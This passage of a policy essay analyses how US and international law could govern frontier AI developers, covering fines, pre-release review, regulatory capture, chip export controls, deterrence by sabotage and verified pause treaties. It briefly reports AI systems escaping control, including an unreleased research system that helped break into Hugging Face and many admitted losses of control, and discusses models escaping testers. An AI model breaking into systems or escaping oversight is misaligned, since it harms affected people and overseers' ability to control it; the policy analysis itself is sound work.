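| Schatz and Warner's Senate bill | Up to $250,000 per violation | 0.5% |
| Hawley and Blumenthal: releasing a model without taking part in testing | At least $1 million | 2% or more |
| FRONTIER: breaking the transparency or verification rules | Up to $1 million per violation | 2% |
| FRONTIER: defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation | 21% |

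*The shares assume one violation at a time.*

If these fines were the only penalty, a developer would profit from defying even an emergency order. Prosecutors could make defiance unprofitable by counting five or more violations a day, and FRONTIER also makes wilful defiance a crime. Hawley and Blumenthal's $1 million fine is a minimum, so a court could impose a much larger one. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office says the SAFE AI Act will also carry civil penalties, but its announcement doesn't give amounts.

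The fines matter less for a public release than they appear to in the table, because nobody can secretly sell a model to millions of customers. Officials would notice within hours and could order the developer to withdraw it. A company that released a model and withdrew it four days later would gain only those days of sales, and it would lose the goodwill of the agency that judges its next application.

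Withdrawal doesn't work once a developer has published its model's weights, since people all over the world can keep copies. It also has no effect on a model used only inside the company. In both cases, deterrence has to come mostly from the penalty, which must be larger still for internal use because that is easier to hide.

### Danger before release

An unreleased research system helped to break into Hugging Face, so a review that began only when a developer wanted to sell a model would have come too late.

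Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a model. Officials could demand information about a model still in training, including its weights, but they couldn't stop the training or the company's own use of the model. Amodei likewise proposes a power to block deployment, though he would also require prompt reporting of safety incidents.

FRONTIER would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use and letting verifiers demand the largest developers' unredacted records at any time. Developers would also have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whereas California requires a report only if someone is killed or injured. The broader reporting rule alone would probably have covered most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general.

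The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, since evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. Hashim and colleagues add that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, could make developers set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers come closest to the common rule on speed that had such a large effect in Gan's model. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in asking the Senate for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

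A review that covers only release could even make the race between developers worse. While a model waits for approval, its developer earns nothing from it but can still use it for research. The developer might also use some of the computing power that would have served customers to build its next model. It would lose revenue but would not fall far behind its rivals.

Approval before training raises a different problem, because there is no model to test yet. Officials would have to judge the developer's plan: how much computing power it will use, how it will guard the weights, who will monitor the model, and which results would make it stop training. They could then require further approval partway through training, before internal use, and before release. Officials would have better evidence at each stage, but each additional approval could also delay a useful model.

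### Capture by the companies it regulates

An approval system can end up serving the industry it regulates. Established companies have the money to shape its rules, and they may welcome burdens that keep competitors out. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. OpenAI had advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

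The worry is reasonable, because the same approval cost would weigh more on a smaller developer. If approval cost $20 million, it would add 0.2% to the expenses of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 20% to those of one that spends $100 million. Supporters of FRONTIER reply, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, that the bill applies to companies that make large research investments, so smaller ones avoid the burden. This protects most start-ups, but not a company that grows large enough to challenge its rivals and then has to follow rules they helped to write.

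Having fewer competitors might improve safety, as it did in Gan's model. But customers would probably pay more, and a few companies would hold a great deal of power.

Capture can also make evaluators lenient. Bullock's warning about cheap audits applies wherever a developer can choose its evaluator and pay for the work. FRONTIER's licensing rules and the yearly report it requires on verifiers' independence from the industry should help. Congress could go further by having the regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, so that a company could not choose the most lenient one.

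### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can use that power to threaten a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks fear of this explains much of Anthropic's draft, because a capricious executive branch had already targeted the company. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models only over the four dangers he named, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

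FRONTIER gives an example of such protection. The Commerce Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

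These safeguards answer the objection better than having no law would. Officials already influence releases informally, as when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after they raised concerns. FRONTIER's orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would limit their discretion as well as give them a new power. But no procedure fully protects a company from officials who act in bad faith, and a wrongful 45-day order could cost it more than $2 billion at the value assumed here. Anthropic's draft gives more protection by requiring a court order first, but a dangerous model might spread during the court proceedings.

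### Slow or ignorant regulators

Amodei himself raises the objection that regulators often lack the knowledge to make good decisions. He also says that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get approved in America and Europe. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

Congress could set a deadline for the regulator's decision, such as 60 days, but it would have to choose what happens when the regulator misses it. If the agency is understaffed, automatic approval will allow the release of dangerous models, and making developers wait will delay safe ones. A deadline therefore works only if the regulator has enough staff, and Europe's AI Office already struggles to recruit them.

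More staff won't help if nobody knows how to do the tests. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't yet say when they have tested enough to call it safe. The article gives this as a reason to license private verifiers, because a market for their work would draw money and talent into the science of measurement. It might, but verifiers can't sell tests that nobody has invented, and until such tests exist, a regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to refuse every model.

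A regulator could begin with things it can check, such as whether the developer has isolated its test environment, whether people review alarms promptly, and whether thieves could copy the weights. These checks wouldn't prove that a model is harmless, but any of them might have revealed weaknesses like those behind the incidents of 2026, and an examiner could do them without understanding how the model works.

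### Lost benefits

Reviewing a model delays its benefits. Suppose a review takes two months and the public loses $2 billion in benefits each month. The review is worth its $4 billion cost if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.04 percentage points. If the worst plausible disaster would cost $50 billion, the review would have to lower the chance by more than eight percentage points. Requiring approval is therefore much easier to justify for the few models that could cause an enormous disaster than for AI in general.

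Regulators may be too cautious, because the public blames them for disasters they permit but rarely notices the benefits they prevent. For example, the Food and Drug Administration banned strep A vaccine trials for decades. Amodei accepts this criticism for medicine and wants faster approval of drugs that AI helps to discover. With frontier AI models, however, he worries more about missing a serious danger than about slowing progress.

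Congress could reduce the losses by letting a developer release a model to a limited group while the review continues. Hospitals and laboratories could start using it under supervision, and the evaluators would learn how it behaves with real users. This would suit a model whose main danger is misuse by criminals, since the developer could choose its first customers. It would suit a model that might escape from its testers much less well.

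## Developers that a national law does not reach

Fines, damages, prison terms and approval rules depend on a court or regulator with power over the developer. Critics of strong AI laws therefore say they are self-defeating, because if one country punishes unsafe development heavily, the work will move somewhere more lenient or a rival state will take the lead. Amodei wants legislation but accepts much of this argument. He wrote in January 2026 that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because nobody can enforce a halt.

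The objection lumps together companies that relocate, foreign companies and government projects. They respond to quite different kinds of pressure.

### A company that moves abroad

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's rules were too strict. OpenAI stayed, and in 2026 the European Commission was questioning it about the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell there, wherever their headquarters are, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up its European customers. If complying costs $1.4 billion a year and those customers bring in $10 billion of profit, the developer will comply.

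Restricting market access doesn't help against a developer that trains a dangerous model abroad and uses it only for its own research, but controlling chips can. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exemption. A developer that moved its headquarters from California to Singapore to avoid a safety law would lose that exemption and need a US licence to get advanced chips for its data centres there. The government wrote the rule to keep chips from reaching China, but Congress could make safe development a condition of such licences.

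### A foreign company

A Chinese developer with few American customers has little to fear from an American fine, especially if it gives its models away. American officials therefore try to limit the chips such a developer can buy or rent.

Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. The November rule is meant to stop them from getting round export restrictions this way, according to BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, that many H100s would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Data centres that were already over the limit have until mid-February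 2027 to get a licence.

The government can't punish the Chinese developer, so it threatens the developer's suppliers. But the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer could spread its work across several unconnected data centres that each stay below the limit. The rule also formally repeals export controls on model weights, which the government had already said it wouldn't enforce.

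### A government project

A government that builds frontier AI itself can exempt the project from its own laws. Fining the project would only move money between the government's own accounts. Foreign courts have little power to make it pay, and a government that thinks its survival depends on AI won't abandon the project to save a few billion dollars. The same problem exists within the United States, where California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

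Only other states can put much pressure on such a project, through sanctions, treaties or threats to disable it.

### How close the rival is

The case against one country acting alone assumes that a less careful rival is close behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but as of December 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

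The gap in computing power is much wider. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

In chip production, China is even further behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, as its Chinese competitor Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying these figures implies that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

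China's share of existing supercomputers is larger than those ratios suggest, presumably because many of its machines contain foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and buggy. How close China comes therefore depends partly on US export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

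China can be close in capability with much less computing power because following takes fewer resources than leading. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Gan derived that share from assumptions about the gap and did not measure it. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap. A country with a six-month lead could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing it.

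The rival may or may not be less careful. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's rate, but that is a modelling choice. After the incidents of 2026, American developers can't assume that they are more careful than their rivals.

### Whether removing safeguards buys security

Some politicians and companies present safety rules as a danger to national security. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and OpenAI, which warned about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

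The first claim is that speed produces a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards gains only a brief advantage. The second claim is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation. The third claim is that getting ahead makes a country safer. Abiri argues that without safeguards, a country's enemies would use its models to spread disinformation and develop biological weapons, and its developers would eventually deploy AI they couldn't control.

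People who prioritize winning the AI race can accept that leads are short but argue that a few months might be decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. Supporters of racing can also say that Abiri's evidence on innovation is weakest for the rules that matter most, such as one that keeps a finished model off the market.

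This is a good reason to protect a lead, but not to remove safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a country ran such a process at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". The lead would then be valuable mainly because the country could give up some of it to proceed more cautiously.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without the threat of force. They also reject a national project to dominate AI, because rivals would attack it before it succeeded. They propose using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that seeks a monopoly on the most powerful AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have good reason to disable the project first.

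Rivals would begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next threats, in order of severity, are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, missile strikes, and wider hostilities. The milder steps have precedents, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

Sabotage differs from a fine because it takes away the gain. Suppose a state spends $200 billion on a project that would be worth $2 trillion to it, and p is the chance that a rival disables the project. The state can expect to gain

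(1 − p) × $2 trillion − $200 billion,

so it will try unless p is above 90%. If sabotage also led to sanctions or fighting that cost the state another $2 trillion, a chance above 45% would deter it. But the rival would suffer from the fighting too, which makes the heavier threat harder to believe.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists two conditions for stability: each side must be able to see enough of what the other is doing, and each must be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues add several more:

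- Each side must know which projects the other would attack, and how, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.
- Data centres must remain vulnerable. The authors think burying them would take years longer and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- States should build large data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from governments and groups that might ignore the threat.
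- Inspectors must be able to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

The last condition is especially hard to meet because the same company, and often the same data centre, may do both. AI also improves gradually, so a rival may never see a clear moment to act. It could attack a company that is still only building chatbots, or wait until the project has succeeded.

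Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing but warn that deterrence could cause military escalation. They add that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and every dispute over a training run would carry a risk of war.

MAIM would also do little to deter everyday carelessness, since no state would bomb a data centre over a badly monitored test. Even if the threat worked perfectly, each country would still need its own laws against most of the unsafe conduct seen in 2026.

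### A treaty with enforcement clauses

States could instead agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors might locate computing power, confirm that nobody is using it for a large training run, and check that model evaluations are authentic.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows what a complete agreement might contain. The United States and China would sign first and invite others to join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the main limits:

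- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and inspectors would monitor any training above 10²².
- Owners of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.
- An international technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards.
- Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier, including work on more efficient AI chips.

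Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models. But Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. The treaty would also require each state to punish its own researchers severely enough to deter them from banned work, so it would depend on national criminal law, and the crime would still be difficult to define.

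A state accused of a violation would have five days to answer. If the treaty's Executive Council confirmed the violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members could also restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could launch narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks, but would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the dangerous work stopped. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

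The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would decide unanimously. Unless a member accused of a violation loses its vote, each country could block any finding against itself. Each would then have to rely on its own power to act against the other, so the treaty would work much like MAIM between its two most important signatories, but with better inspections and agreed limits on the use of force.

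Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. Tanner and colleagues describe China and the United States building separate institutions in the summer of 2026. China signed up 29 countries for its World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States expanded Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. President Trump's executive order of June 2 expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models in the United States.

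### Why a pause becomes harder to police

A pause between two countries might not last even if both governments wanted it. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. Either can cheat in secret, and if the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are racing again.

In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If q is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth

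3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q,

which is no better than 2.5 when q is at least 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter a calculating government without being close to certain of catching it. But if a government miscalculated and cheated anyway, it would succeed about 68% of the time.

"In time" means before the follower catches up with the paused leader. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins later therefore runs faster, so inspectors have less time to find it and monitoring becomes more expensive. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race.

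| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Share of the gain that monitoring uses up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 57% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 120% |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

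The pause could last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree to one if it cost twice as much. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the limit to 25.5 months by making cooperation more valuable. Slower growth in computing power would also help, which is an argument for MIRI's controls on chip factories and chip research. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and the two countries could not begin an agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

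The dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the model, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting.

Greater danger can also weaken the threat that holds the agreement together. Gan replaced the example's mild risks with those of the full model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. For the first six months, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a race, so its threat to race wasn't credible. Safety research during the pause then made a race less deadly and the threat credible, but the agreement could hold only from about month 6 to month 10. MAIM may have the same weakness, since a state that fears war more than its rival's AI won't carry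 out its threat.

### What one country's law can still do

All five companies that Epoch AI counts at the frontier of computing power are American, so an American law could bind every current leader at once. A single company that holds back cannot restrain the others. How much such a law would achieve depends on how it slows the companies down.

In Gan's model of three racing labs, the strictest rule applied to all three cut the risk of catastrophe to 6%, but it would let a foreign rival overtake them after about 14 months. Gan's newer paper compares policies that a leading country might adopt while a follower races at full speed. The results depend on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project, perhaps by disabling it.

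| Leading country's policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both projects run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Cap on the risk in any one month | 97% | 99% |

A cap on monthly risk reduces the danger from the leader's own models. But it slows the leader most towards the end, when AI is most dangerous, giving the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous models. A law that spread the delay more evenly would do better. Most of the American bills would shrink the lead less than any of these policies, because a two-month review before release delays sales while research continues.

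A national law can also slow the follower by requiring developers to guard their methods. In the model, halving the rate at which ideas spread abroad lets the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12, and lowers the risk from 29% to 18% if the first country to finish ends the danger.

Safety research, by contrast, should be shared. If both projects run to completion, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk, but this falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Congress could therefore require developers to publish their safety research and keep their capability research secret, though officials would often struggle to tell the two apart.
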